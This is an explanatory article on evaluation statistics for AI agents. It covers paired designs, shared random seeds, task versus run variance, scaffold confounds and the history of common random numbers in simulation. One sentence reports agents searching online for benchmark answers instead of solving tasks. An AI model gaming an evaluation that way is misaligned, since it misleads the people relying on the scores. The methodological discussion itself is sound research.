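# Paired comparisons and shared random seeds in head-to-head tests of AI agents

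## Why comparing two agents is noisy

An AI agent is a language model or other program that acts in several steps to complete a task, together with the software and tools around it. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with an agreed scoring method, and publish the share of tasks each agent solves. Part of any gap between two such shares is luck. A paired comparison gives both agents the same tasks, starting conditions and random draws, as far as the evaluator can arrange it. Whatever affects both agents alike then cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. Simulation researchers call this method common random numbers.

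If agent A solves 33% of a benchmark and agent B solves 31%, the gap may be due to chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives this example and measures the noise on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for agents to repair, where those scores would mean 165 and 155 tasks solved. When each agent ran through the benchmark ten times, its best and worst results differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. At the typical spread in these results, an evaluator needs about nine full passes per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point improvement, and 36 passes, or 18,000 attempts, for a one-point improvement.

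Jarmak (2026) reports a smaller case in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. One configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054 on a family of five tasks, and by 0.300 on one of those tasks. When Jarmak ran each configuration on the family three times, the overall lead fell to 0.0035, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero, and the two configurations tied on the task that had shown the 0.300 gap. Most of the original lead came from one unusually low score for the weaker configuration.

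### Where the luck comes in

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Its score is the number the grader assigns at the end, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent's benchmark result is the average score over its runs. A run's trajectory is the full sequence of the agent's outputs and the environment's responses. Two runs can follow quite different trajectories and still get the same score.

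Most chance events in a computer come from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output looks random. The random seed is the number that starts the generator and fixes every draw it produces. A random stream is a sequence of draws that the programmer reserves for one purpose, such as the arrival of simulated customers or the word choices of one model. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) shows how a draw turns into text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If four tokens have probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, the program lays them end to end between 0 and 1, and a draw of 0.45 selects the third token, which covers 0.30 to 0.60. With the same draw and probabilities, the program picks the same token every time.

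Token sampling is only one of the places where chance gets into a run.

| Source | What varies | Can an evaluator normally fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Which problems the agent faces, and how hard they are | Yes, with one list for both agents |
| Starting state | Files, software versions, database contents | Yes, from a saved copy |
| Later environment events | Arrivals, breakdowns, dice rolls | Yes in a seeded simulator, no in a live setting |
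| Token sampling | Which words the model happens to choose | Often on the evaluator's own machines, rarely through a company's interface |
| Serving hardware | Rounding inside the model, memory, speed, time-outs | Partly |
| Tool outputs | Search results, web pages, clock times, errors | Only by recording or simulating the tools |
| Grader | The verdict on the finished work | Yes for fixed automatic tests, partly for a human or model judge |

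The factors in the first two rows are easy to control, but two runs with the same task name may still be different tasks. In one experiment Jarmak had planned, one arm altered the software repository before the agent saw it and the other did not. Jarmak treated the pairing as invalid because the two agents would have started from different states under the same task name.

Control over token sampling has become harder to get for models that a company hosts. OpenAI offered a seed setting but promised only a "best effort" at repeatable sampling. A user on the company's forum (*Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*) could not find the setting in OpenAI's newer Responses interface and found it marked as deprecated in the older one. Microsoft warns that responses to identical seeded requests still vary, and vary more when the permitted output is longer, which is a problem for agents because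 they tend to write a lot. Cohere still offers a seed on a 2026 model but cautions that updates may invalidate it. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the model ignores temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of tokens, and two related settings. An evaluator who runs an open model on their own machines avoids these problems with the seed itself.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, does not make runs repeatable. A server usually processes several requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. Hydari and Iqbal point out that when two tokens are nearly tied, such a tiny change can reverse their ranking, after which everything the model writes may differ.

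Memory and time limits also affect results. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), one Claude model's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, was 6 percentage points higher with no resource cap than under strict enforcement of the recommended resources. Part of the gap arose because the system killed programs that briefly used too much memory. But generous limits also let the agent install large software packages and try approaches that tight limits rule out. Both agents therefore need identical limits for a fair comparison, and the result still holds only for those limits. Anthropic's engineers also noticed, without measuring it formally, that success rates drifted with the time of day. A company can dedicate hardware to its own tests, which outsiders cannot easily do. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used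 Anthropic's method to recalibrate the time, processor and memory allowances of their tasks, and version 4.0 produces fewer time-outs and errors than version 3.0.

A language model judge can add noise because it samples its own tokens and may give different verdicts on the same finished work. A fixed test suite normally gives the same verdict each time.

### The quantity to estimate

A person choosing between A and B wants to know the difference in their expected scores, Δ = E[A] − E[B]. An agent's expected score is the average it would get over all the tasks and random draws the test is meant to represent. The observed gap of two points is one estimate of Δ.

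In an independent design, the evaluator draws conditions (tasks, seeds or both) separately for each agent. Evaluators who call a design "independent" should specify which of these they drew separately. In a paired design, the evaluator matches each run of A with a run of B under shared conditions and analyses the differences within pairs.

Both designs estimate the same Δ, as long as each agent, taken on its own, gets the same mix of tasks and draws as it would in the independent design. This is because the expected value of a difference equals the difference of the expected values, E[A − B] = E[A] − E[B], whether or not A and B are independent. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compares the two estimators for simulations and shows that both are unbiased, meaning that neither is systematically too high or too low.

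Many other ways of reducing noise, such as lowering the temperature, also change what the test measures. Bjarnason and colleagues measured an agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview at 31.4% with its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature zero, so an evaluator who lowered the temperature to zero would have been measuring a much weaker agent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature for that reason, unless the low temperature is itself under study. A paired design must also use many seeds, because using one seed for every pair gives a steady result that applies only to that seed.

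### What pairing does to the variance

The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its expected value. For the difference between two scores, that distance is

(A − B) − (E[A] − E[B]) = (A − E[A]) − (B − E[B]).

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of A's deviation, plus the square of B's deviation, minus twice their product. Averaging each term then gives

**Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).**

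The last term contains the covariance, the average product of the two deviations. The covariance is positive when the agents tend to do well or badly together. With n independently drawn pairs, the variance of the average difference is the whole expression divided by n.

In an independent design, the covariance is zero, so the variance of the difference between the agents' scores is Var(A) + Var(B). Sharing conditions changes only the covariance. Var(A) and Var(B) stay the same because each agent still faces the same distribution of random conditions.

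A pass-or-fail score with success probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.221 for the 33% agent in the opening example and 0.214 for the 31% agent. If the agents had been tested on separate sets of 500 tasks, the standard error of the gap (the square root of its variance) would be √(0.435/500), or 2.9 percentage points. The 95% interval around the two-point lead would then run from about −3.8 to +7.8 points.

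Now suppose both agents take the same 500 tasks. If their successes were unrelated, A would solve about 114 tasks that B failed, and B would solve about 104 that A failed. If their successes had a correlation of 0.9, those counts would be about 16 and 6. A leads by ten tasks in both cases, but 16 against 6 is much stronger evidence that A is better. The standard error falls to 0.9 points with the higher correlation. The two overall percentages are the same in both cases. As Jarmak notes, the covariance cannot be recovered from published averages, which is a good reason to publish results task by task.

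### The saving factor

The paired correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances), which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1. If both agents' scores have the same variance σ², the paired variance is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n, against 2σ²/m for an independent design with m runs per agent. The two are equal when

m/n = 1/(1 − ρ).

This ratio is the saving factor: how many times more runs the independent design needs for the same precision.

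| Paired correlation ρ | Variance, relative to an independent design | Saving factor | Standard error of the 33% v 31% gap, 500 runs per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 130% | 0.77 | 3.4 points |
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 2.9 points |
| 0.3 | 70% | 1.43 | 2.5 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 | 2.1 points |
| 0.9 | 10% | 10 | 0.9 points |

The gains come late. Going from no correlation to 0.5 halves the bill, while going from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts it by a further factor of five. At zero correlation pairing does no harm to the precision, and with a negative correlation it does worse than separate draws. (Readers who consult Miller's paper will find a worked example in which a correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. That is a slip of arithmetic: Miller's own formula takes 1/6 to 1/12, which is a half.)

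When the variances differ, with standard deviations σ₁ for A and σ₂ for B, Sharma's general formula applies:

saving factor = (σ₁² + σ₂²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

Pairing reduces noise less when the two agents' scores have unequal variances, even if the scores are highly correlated. If A's scores have three times the standard deviation of B's, a correlation of 0.9 gives a saving factor of 10/4.6, or about 2.2, compared with 10 for equal variances. Even a perfect correlation would give only 2.5, because B's smaller swings can cancel only part of A's.

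### Three layers to share

Everything now turns on where a positive covariance can come from. It splits into two parts:

Cov(A, B) = Cov(E[A | task], E[B | task]) + E[Cov(A, B | task)].

Here E[A | task] is A's expected score on a task, averaged over everything else that can vary. The first part is positive when the same tasks are hard for both agents, and an evaluator gets it just by giving both agents the same task, the outermost layer. It is the only part available in most published comparisons of language models. Miller's analysis assumes this, treating any remaining luck within a question as unrelated between the two models.

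The second part is how much the two agents' scores vary together on the same task across matched pairs of runs. It is zero when the runs use separate random draws. The evaluator can raise it by sharing the environment's randomness, so that the same customers arrive or the same machine breaks down in both runs. The innermost layer, the random draws that pick each agent's words, is the most delicate of the three to share. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls a fixed seed brittle because it works only on the exact same model. Two agents under comparison usually contain different models, so the same draw of 0.45 that selects one word from A's probabilities may select an unrelated word from B's.

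## Giving both agents the same tasks

Giving both agents the same tasks removes differences in difficulty between two task lists. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, the second may only have had an easier exam. A ten-point gap on the same exam is better evidence, as Wang points out in arguing that evaluators should compare models question by question. Results still vary because agent A may be further ahead on some tasks than on others, and because chance affects every run.

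### Separating task variance from run variance

Suppose an evaluator draws n tasks at random from a large pool and runs k matched pairs on each. On task i the agents have expected scores a_i and b_i, and the true difference between them is δ_i = a_i − b_i. One pair of runs gives δ_i plus an error that averages zero over many pairs. The variance of that error is

v_A,i + v_B,i − 2c_i,

where v_A,i and v_B,i are the two agents' run variances on the task and c_i is the covariance that shared seeds create between their runs. Averaging k pairs, each with fresh draws, divides this by k.

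A task's average difference therefore varies across the pool for two reasons: δ_i changes from task to task, and some run error remains. By the law of total variance the two contributions add. Averaging over n independent tasks then divides the sum by n:

**Var = (1/n)[Var(δ_i) + (1/k)·E(v_A,i + v_B,i − 2c_i)].**

The task term is Var(δ_i)/n, and the run term is the rest. Difficulty that both agents share does not affect the task term, because a task that is 40 points harder for both leaves δ_i unchanged. If the tasks were drawn separately for each agent, Var(a_i) + Var(b_i) would replace Var(δ_i), and all of that difficulty would count as noise.

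In the formula, seeds affect only c_i and repeats affect only k. Both variables are in the run term, so neither seeds nor repeats can reduce the task term.

### A worked example

An evaluator draws 100 tasks from a pool that is half easy and half hard. On easy tasks, agent A succeeds with probability 0.9 and agent B with probability 0.8. On hard tasks, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2. Overall, A succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%.

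If each agent gets its own random tasks, the variance of one difference is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.49.

If both agents get the same tasks, δ_i is 0.1 on every task, so Var(δ_i) is zero. A's run variance is 0.09 on easy tasks and 0.21 on hard ones, which averages 0.15. B's run variance is 0.16 on both kinds of task. The variance of one difference therefore falls to 0.15 + 0.16 = 0.31.

If shared seeds work perfectly, a single draw between 0 and 1 decides both runs. On an easy task, A succeeds if the draw is below 0.9 and B if it is below 0.8, so the results differ only when the draw is between 0.8 and 0.9. On a hard task, they differ only when it is between 0.2 and 0.3. A's score minus B's is therefore 1 in a tenth of pairs and 0 in the rest, with variance 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. This is the lowest variance that sharing seeds could give with these success rates.

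This example is favorable to pairing because A leads by the same amount on every task. If B instead succeeds with probability 0.6 on easy tasks and 0.4 on hard ones, its overall rate is still 50%, but A leads by 0.3 on the easy half and trails by 0.1 on the hard half, so Var(δ_i) is 0.04.

| Design, 100 tasks per agent | A leads by 0.1 on every task | A leads by 0.3 on half, trails by 0.1 on half |
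|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks, one run each | 0.49 (7.0 points) | 0.49 (7.0 points) |
| Same tasks, one run each | 0.31 (5.6 points) | 0.43 (6.6 points) |
| Same tasks, four runs each, separate seeds | 0.08 (2.8 points) | 0.14 (3.7 points) |
| Same tasks, one run each, perfectly shared seeds | 0.09 (3.0 points) | 0.19 (4.4 points) |
| Same tasks, unlimited runs | 0 | 0.04 (2.0 points) |

The table gives the variance per task, with the standard error of the overall gap in brackets. In the right-hand column, sharing the tasks helps much less, and a standard error of two points remains no matter how many runs are added.

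An evaluator who knew in advance which tasks were hard could give each agent a different set of 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, and would also get 0.31 in the left-hand column. Giving both agents the same tasks achieves that balance without this knowledge.

### When the task term disappears

The task term disappears only if the benchmark's tasks are the whole population of interest. The δ_i are then fixed numbers, and their average is the quantity the evaluator wants. Wang gives two cases: a driving theory test whose questions are all public, and a set of important open problems that someone wants solved. A firm choosing an agent for a fixed list of routine jobs would be in the same position.

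Most benchmarks sample a larger set of possible tasks. Miller treats the questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population", since people read the score as a sign of a general skill. Anyone who concludes from a lead on SWE-Bench-Verified that A repairs software better than B has to keep the task term, however many times both agents repeat the 500 problems. Wang criticises error bars that come only from rerunning a benchmark because they leave out the chance involved in which questions its makers chose.

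### How much variance comes from difficulty

Sharing tasks helps most when difficulty accounts for much of each agent's variance. Statisticians measure that share with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). For agent A it is

ICC = Var(a_i) / [Var(a_i) + E(v_A,i)].

At an ICC of 1 the agent gets the same result every time it repeats a task. At 0 every task is equally hard for it, and all the variance comes from the runs. If the two agents use separate seeds, their paired correlation is

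ρ = r × √(ICC_A × ICC_B),

where r is the correlation between their expected scores across tasks. The ICC therefore limits what shared tasks can do. Two agents that find exactly the same tasks hard (r = 1), each with an ICC of 0.5, reach a paired correlation of 0.5 and a saving factor of 2 if their variances are equal. With ICCs of 0.75 the factor could reach 4.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the ICC on two sets of questions. GAIA tests reasoning and tool use at three levels of difficulty, and FRAMES requires a model to combine facts from several documents. They ran most models 64 times on every question, counted time-outs as failures and used another language model as the grader. These are their results for two OpenAI models with web search:

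| Questions | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 (53) | 22.7% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
| GAIA level 2 (86) | 23.2% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| GAIA level 3 (26) | 6.6% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 0.629 |
| FRAMES (sample of 50) | 63.5% | 0.735 | 77.3% | 0.496 |

The intraclass correlation (ICC) ranged from 0.496 to 0.735 across the eight models tested on FRAMES, so task difficulty explains at least half of the variance for most but not all of them.

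The level 3 row also shows that repeating runs does little to reduce the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. GPT-5 made 1,664 attempts at those 26 questions, and the 95% interval around its 44.2% score still ran from 28.1% to 60.4%. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore recommend more tasks over more repeats when the total number of runs is fixed. If task variance is five times run variance, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. The reduction is smaller in a paired comparison because the difficulty shared by both agents cancels out. It would be 47% with the figures in the right-hand column of the worked example.

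Mustahsan and colleagues are less convincing when they read the ICC as a measure of an agent's consistency. Their published figures imply a run variance of only about 0.04 for GPT-4o on level 3, against 0.09 for GPT-5, even though GPT-4o's ICC of 0.304 makes it look like the most erratic result in the table. GPT-4o failed almost every question, so its results varied little between runs or between questions, and the lack of variation between questions made its ICC low. They also advise developers to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too. That rule would cast doubt on GPT-5's 14-point lead on FRAMES, but the reliability of a lead depends on the paired differences, and a single agent's ICC contains no information about them.

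Using few repeats also inflates the ICC. Mustahsan and colleagues estimate task variance from the spread of the task averages, which still contain run noise. With two runs per question, this method would turn a true ICC of 0.561 into about 0.64. They report 0.648 for GPT-4o on GAIA level 1 after two runs, falling to 0.561 after 64, so the bias can account for nearly all of the drop. Wang gives a correction that subtracts this noise and shows that the correction matters most for paired differences, where the task variance is small.

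### An estimate for SWE-Bench-Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent ten times on the same 500 problems and published the mean and standard deviation of the results. Those two numbers allow a rough estimate of the task share. They do not report the estimate below, which is an original calculation from their table.

If all 500 tasks were equally hard, a full pass through the benchmark would be like flipping a coin 500 times, with probability p of heads on each flip. The fraction solved would have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/500), the binomial standard error. When tasks differ in difficulty, repeated passes through a fixed list vary less than that, because an agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others. Dividing the observed variance by the binomial variance gives the share that comes from the runs. The remainder is the task share, also called the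 ICC.

| Model and surrounding software, recommended temperature | Mean solved | Observed standard deviation | Binomial standard error | Task share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% | 0.7 points | 1.7 points | 82% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% | 1.4 points | 1.9 points | 46% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% | 1.0 points | 2.1 points | 77% |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 1.5 points | 2.1 points | 50% |
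| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 1.1 points | 2.2 points | 74% |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% | 1.5 points | 2.1 points | 50% |

Each row's estimate is unreliable, because ten runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. An observed standard deviation of 1.5 points is compatible with a true value from 1.0 to 2.7, which would put the task share anywhere from zero to about 76%. The twelve estimates of the task share, including those from runs at temperature zero, range from 7% to 82%. Pooling all twelve gives 51%, with a 95% interval of very roughly 33% to 63%.

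Standard deviations estimated from fewer runs are even less reliable. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents speed up existing programs, reports standard deviations from three runs, ranging from 0.6 points for one agent to 3.9 for another. Chance could produce that range even if the scores of all eight agents were equally variable.

Task-by-task results are far more informative than totals. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, Wang found that estimates of run noise had about 500 times as much variance when they were calculated from the five totals instead of the individual answers.

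Bjarnason and colleagues also report how often an agent succeeds at least once in five attempts, and how often it succeeds all five times. These figures use the task-level results, so we can use them to check the earlier estimates. For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym they are 52.9% and 15.5%. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, they would be about 88% and 0.5%, so the tasks clearly differ a lot. Fitting a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) to the success rates gives a task share of 56% to 62% for this agent, compared with the earlier estimate of 50%. For Devstral-2 with nano-agent it gives 71% to 73%, compared with 74%.

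A task share of a half or somewhat more also agrees with a rule of thumb that Wang derived from comparisons of thousands of pairs of models. On most benchmarks, including SWE-Bench-Verified, the variance of a paired difference is close to the variance of one model's score. An independent design would have twice that variance, so giving both models the same questions has a saving factor of about 2. Wang's model of question difficulty, which assumes that the same questions are hard for both models, predicts this result because it makes the task share exactly one half. The rule fails on multiple-choice tests where models score little better than chance.

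The share of variance that lies between tasks can be much higher when agents behave consistently. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, and repeats 50 tasks with five seeds. With the standard interface, the agent earned full marks in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on two tasks, and in no runs on six tasks. Based on those counts, about 93% of the variance is between tasks. Repeating such a test adds little information, and the paired difference between this agent and a rival that failed the same six tasks would have almost no noise.

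When both agents get the same tasks, most of the remaining noise usually comes from variation between runs. Wang compared two models trained from the same starting point on SWE-Bench-Verified and found that the standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the standard error from sampling the models' answers. Averaging each model's results over five consecutive training checkpoints roughly doubled the ratio of the lead to its standard error, from 1.7 to 3.5. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points to be told apart without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and repeated answers.

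### What counts as the same task

Two agents can be given a task with the same name but run it under different conditions, as with Jarmak's altered repository. Such a mismatch shifts the δ_i themselves, so adding tasks and seeds only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

Before the test starts, the tester must decide whether both agents will use the same scaffold. The scaffold, often called the harness, is the software around the model: its prompts, its tools and the logic that controls when to continue or stop. Someone choosing between two finished products should let each keep its own scaffold, since it is part of what they would buy. To find out which model is better, the tester must run both in the same scaffold.

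Even when both agents use the same scaffold, the result may hold only for that scaffold. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, Devstral-2 beats DeepSWE-preview by 32 points with nano-agent but by only half a point with R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview's developers had trained it inside R2E-Gym, so a shared scaffold can still favour one agent. The budgets also differed, with up to 500 tool calls per run in nano-agent and up to 100 in R2E-Gym.

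Estimates of how much scaffolds matter vary widely. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite a drop from 68% to 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50 software problems when only the scaffold changed. That drop is more than three standard errors even without pairing, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found paired differences of only 0 to 8 points for two models in three scaffolds on another 50 tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports shifts of up to 0.267 (four tasks) on 15 customer-service tasks, but rerunning one configuration unchanged moved its score by 0.133 (two tasks).

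Zhang and colleagues argue that scaffolds often matter more than models on long tasks. They would accept comparisons that either use one scaffold for every model or test every model in every scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed nearly 30,000 runs of 54 models in 13 scaffolds and could not tell whether models or scaffolds contributed more to overall scores. They estimated an 84% probability that changing the scaffold alters which tasks an agent solves more than changing the model does. This matters for pairing because two agents that solve different tasks have a lower r and a larger Var(δ_i). Hardy and colleagues also calculated that adding unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the advantage a model gets from a particular scaffold does not average out over tasks.

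Published results rarely allow even the simplest matched comparison. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) searched for earlier evaluations of nine models on nine agent benchmarks. Only two of the benchmarks had results for four or more of the listed model configurations in the same scaffold. The researchers then ran 21,730 attempts through common software, at a cost of about $40,000, and still found hidden mismatches. Some providers replaced a model's weights without notice while keeping its name. Resellers could serve the same model at different numerical precisions. One scaffold for an airline customer-service benchmark leaked test data to the agent, so the team had to discard the results from that scaffold.

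Both agents must have the same tools because a tool can change what the task is. Kapoor and colleagues found agents searching for the benchmark online instead of solving the problem. An agent without web access cannot take this shortcut. Limits within the tools must also match. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. One scaffold stopped any command after 30 seconds, while the other two set no limit.

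Identical limits on time, memory and tokens may still affect the two agents differently. On one statistics task in Terminal-Bench, Anthropic found that tight memory limits stopped models that began by installing data-analysis packages, but not models that wrote the mathematics from scratch. Such a limit affects δ_i even when both agents have it. The effect varies by benchmark. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Token budgets can matter more. Vats and Golev found that scaffolds differed by a factor of up to 40 in the tokens they used per solved task, so a cap that one agent never reaches may stop the other halfway through a task.

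Finally, both agents need the same version of the grader, running in an environment that matches the one they worked in. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two scaffolds gave the agent a different copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used. In 13 runs, the agent rebuilt a component with its own copy and the grader then crashed. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, including faulty graders and instructions. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but hardly changed the ranking. The defects largely cancelled out between agents tested on the same version, but a comparison between a score from before the repairs and one from after could be wrong by up to 12 points.

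## When reusing random numbers helps and when it hurts

Matching tasks, limits and graders does not remove the luck within each run. An evaluator can remove some of it by giving both agents the same random draws. Conway, Johnson and Maxwell (1959), in *Some Problems of Digital Systems Simulation*, pointed out that a computer can repeat a sequence of random numbers exactly, so a researcher can test two designs on the same sequence. Barton, Nakayama and Schruben (2017), in *History of Improving Statistical Efficiency*, quote them as calling this "the limiting case of the blocking concept". Blocking means comparing treatments within groups that are as alike as possible, such as neighbouring plots in a field. According to Nelson (2004), in *Stochastic Simulation Research in Management Science*, the idea was older, but the 1959 paper and Conway's (1963) *Some Tactical Problems in Digital Simulation*,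 which also addressed precise comparisons, brought it to management scientists. Both papers also warned that shared inputs make the two systems' outputs correlated, which invalidates many standard tests.

The theory came later, and Heidelberger and Iglehart (1978) still described the method as folklore in *Comparing Stochastic Systems Using Regenerative Simulation with Common Random Numbers*. They knew of few studies that had measured its savings.

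### One task and one draw

Agent A solves a hard task from the earlier worked example with probability 0.3, and agent B solves it with probability 0.2. As before, an agent succeeds when a draw U between 0 and 1 falls below its success rate. The variance of the difference between their results depends on how the evaluator links the two agents' draws.

| Draws | Both succeed | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Variance of A − B |
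|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared: both agents use U | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Separate | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Reversed: A uses U, B uses 1 − U | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

A leads by 0.1 on average in every row. The shared draw has a saving factor of 0.37/0.09, or 4.1. The reversed draw makes the comparison noisier than separate draws because a low U is good for A and bad for B. Any way of linking the draws gives a variance between 0.09 and 0.49, because the chance that both agents succeed must be between 0 and 0.2.

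The good result in the top row depends on both agents succeeding on low draws. Suppose B instead succeeds when U is between 0.3 and 0.5. Its success rate is still 0.2 and it still uses the same draw as A, but the two agents now never succeed together, and the variance is 0.49 again. Sharing a draw helps only when both agents respond to it in the same direction.

### Why a common direction guarantees a gain

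If neither agent's score ever falls as a random draw rises, sharing that draw cannot produce a negative covariance between the scores. Glasserman and Yao (1992) built their theory on this condition, called monotonicity, in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*.

The proof for one draw is short. Write a(U) and b(U) for the two scores, and let U′ be a second, independent draw. The differences a(U) − a(U′) and b(U) − b(U′) never have opposite signs, because whichever draw is higher is at least as good for both agents. Their product is therefore never negative. Multiplying it out and averaging gives

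E[(a(U) − a(U′))(b(U) − b(U′))] = 2Cov(a(U), b(U)),

so the covariance is not negative either.

A real run uses many draws, but the argument extends to them one at a time. If every draw except the last is held fixed, the one-draw proof applies to the last. Averaging over the last draw then gives each agent an expected score that still rises with each earlier draw, so the same proof applies to those. The argument also holds if scores fall as some draws increase, as long as both agents' scores fall with those draws.

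Monotonicity guarantees only the sign of the covariance. If A's score depends only on the first draw and B's only on the second, the covariance is zero even if both responses are monotone.

Glasserman and Yao's basic example is a queue with one server, who takes customers in order of arrival. The time between one arrival and the next is a random gap, and each service takes a random length of time. For the nth customer,

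arrival(n) = arrival(n − 1) + gap(n),

departure(n) = service(n) + max[arrival(n), departure(n − 1)].

The formulas take a maximum because service starts when the customer arrives or when the previous customer leaves, whichever is later. Since they contain only addition and a maximum, a longer service can delay later departures but never make them earlier, whatever the speed of the server.

Suppose three customers need 3, 1 and 2 minutes from a slow server and half as long from a fast one. The table gives the average time, in minutes, a customer spends waiting and being served.

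| Arrival times | Slow server | Fast server | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 and 4 minutes | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 1, 1.5 and 2 minutes | 3.83 | 1.67 | 2.17 |

Bunched arrivals hurt both servers. The measured difference is 1.67 or 2.17 minutes when both face the same arrivals, but it can range from 1.00 to 2.83 minutes when each gets its own. It is smallest when the slow server gets spread-out arrivals and the fast one gets bunched arrivals, and largest when these are swapped.

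Heidelberger and Iglehart proved a similar guarantee for processes in which a higher state now makes higher states more likely at the next step. In their queue and repair workshop examples, pairing reduced the variance by a factor of roughly 5 to 31 compared with independent runs.

### When events change order

Two systems that receive the same draws may still go through events in a different order. A faster server may finish with one customer before the next arrives, while a slower one finishes afterwards. In the simple queue this does no harm. Glasserman and Yao give two conditions under which it is harmless more generally:

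- Once the simulation has scheduled an event, no other event cancels it.
- If the same events happen in a different order, the system ends up with the same events pending.

When both conditions hold, every event time comes from additions, maxima and minima of the random durations, as in the queue. The guarantee then covers any score that rises with those event times, even when the systems have different structures, such as two production lines that differ in the number of machines and the amount of storage between machines.

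The second condition can fail in a queue that serves two types of customer. When a type 1 and a type 2 customer arrive close together, the next service to end is that of whichever customer arrived first. Making type 1 customers arrive sooner therefore speeds up their own departures and delays those of type 2. A researcher who compared type 1 departures in one system with type 2 departures in another could get a higher variance from shared draws than from separate ones. Letting one type interrupt the other's service would break the first condition too.

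The guarantee holds again if the two systems differ only in their service times, because then the order of arrivals can't change. Glasserman and Yao advise readers to "look at what happens when events change order", and to check only the changes that the comparison can cause.

### Inventory models, where sharing can fail

Sharing random draws can barely reduce variance even in inventory tests, where it looks ideal because it seems fair to test two stock policies against the same customer demand. Heidelberger and Iglehart tested policies that refill stock to a level S whenever it falls below a level s. To their surprise, the paired variance was 96% to 97% of the independent variance.

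Using the same random demand for two inventory policies can increase the variance of the difference between them, because stock jumps when a policy reorders. Suppose policy A refills to 10 when stock falls below 6, and policy B refills to 11 when stock falls below 5. A holds 6 units and B holds 10. If nobody buys anything, the stocks stay at 6 and 10. If customers buy two units from each, A falls to 4, reorders and ends at 10, while B falls to 8. The higher demand has raised A's stock and lowered B's. If the two levels of demand are equally likely, the variance of the difference in stock after this period is 9 with shared demand and 5 with separate demand.

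At other times both stocks are well above their reorder levels and fall together, which creates positive covariance. The net covariance over a long simulation depends on which effect is larger. In Heidelberger and Iglehart's cases the two nearly cancelled. Wright and Ramsay (1979), in *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers*, found a typical inventory model in which the net covariance was negative, so shared numbers raised the variance. The likely reason is that the policies reorder at different moments, which is what breaks monotonicity in these models. Wright and Ramsay also found that giving each random input its own stream, shared between the policies, was usually, but not always, the best arrangement.

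Heidelberger and Iglehart improved their results somewhat by reversing the draws whenever the two stocks were in certain combinations of states. They doubted this would help much in general, because finding those combinations can be difficult and time-consuming.

### Why similar systems gain most

Monotonicity determines the sign of the covariance, but the size of the covariance depends more on continuity, which means that a small change to a system produces a small change in its output when the random draws stay the same.

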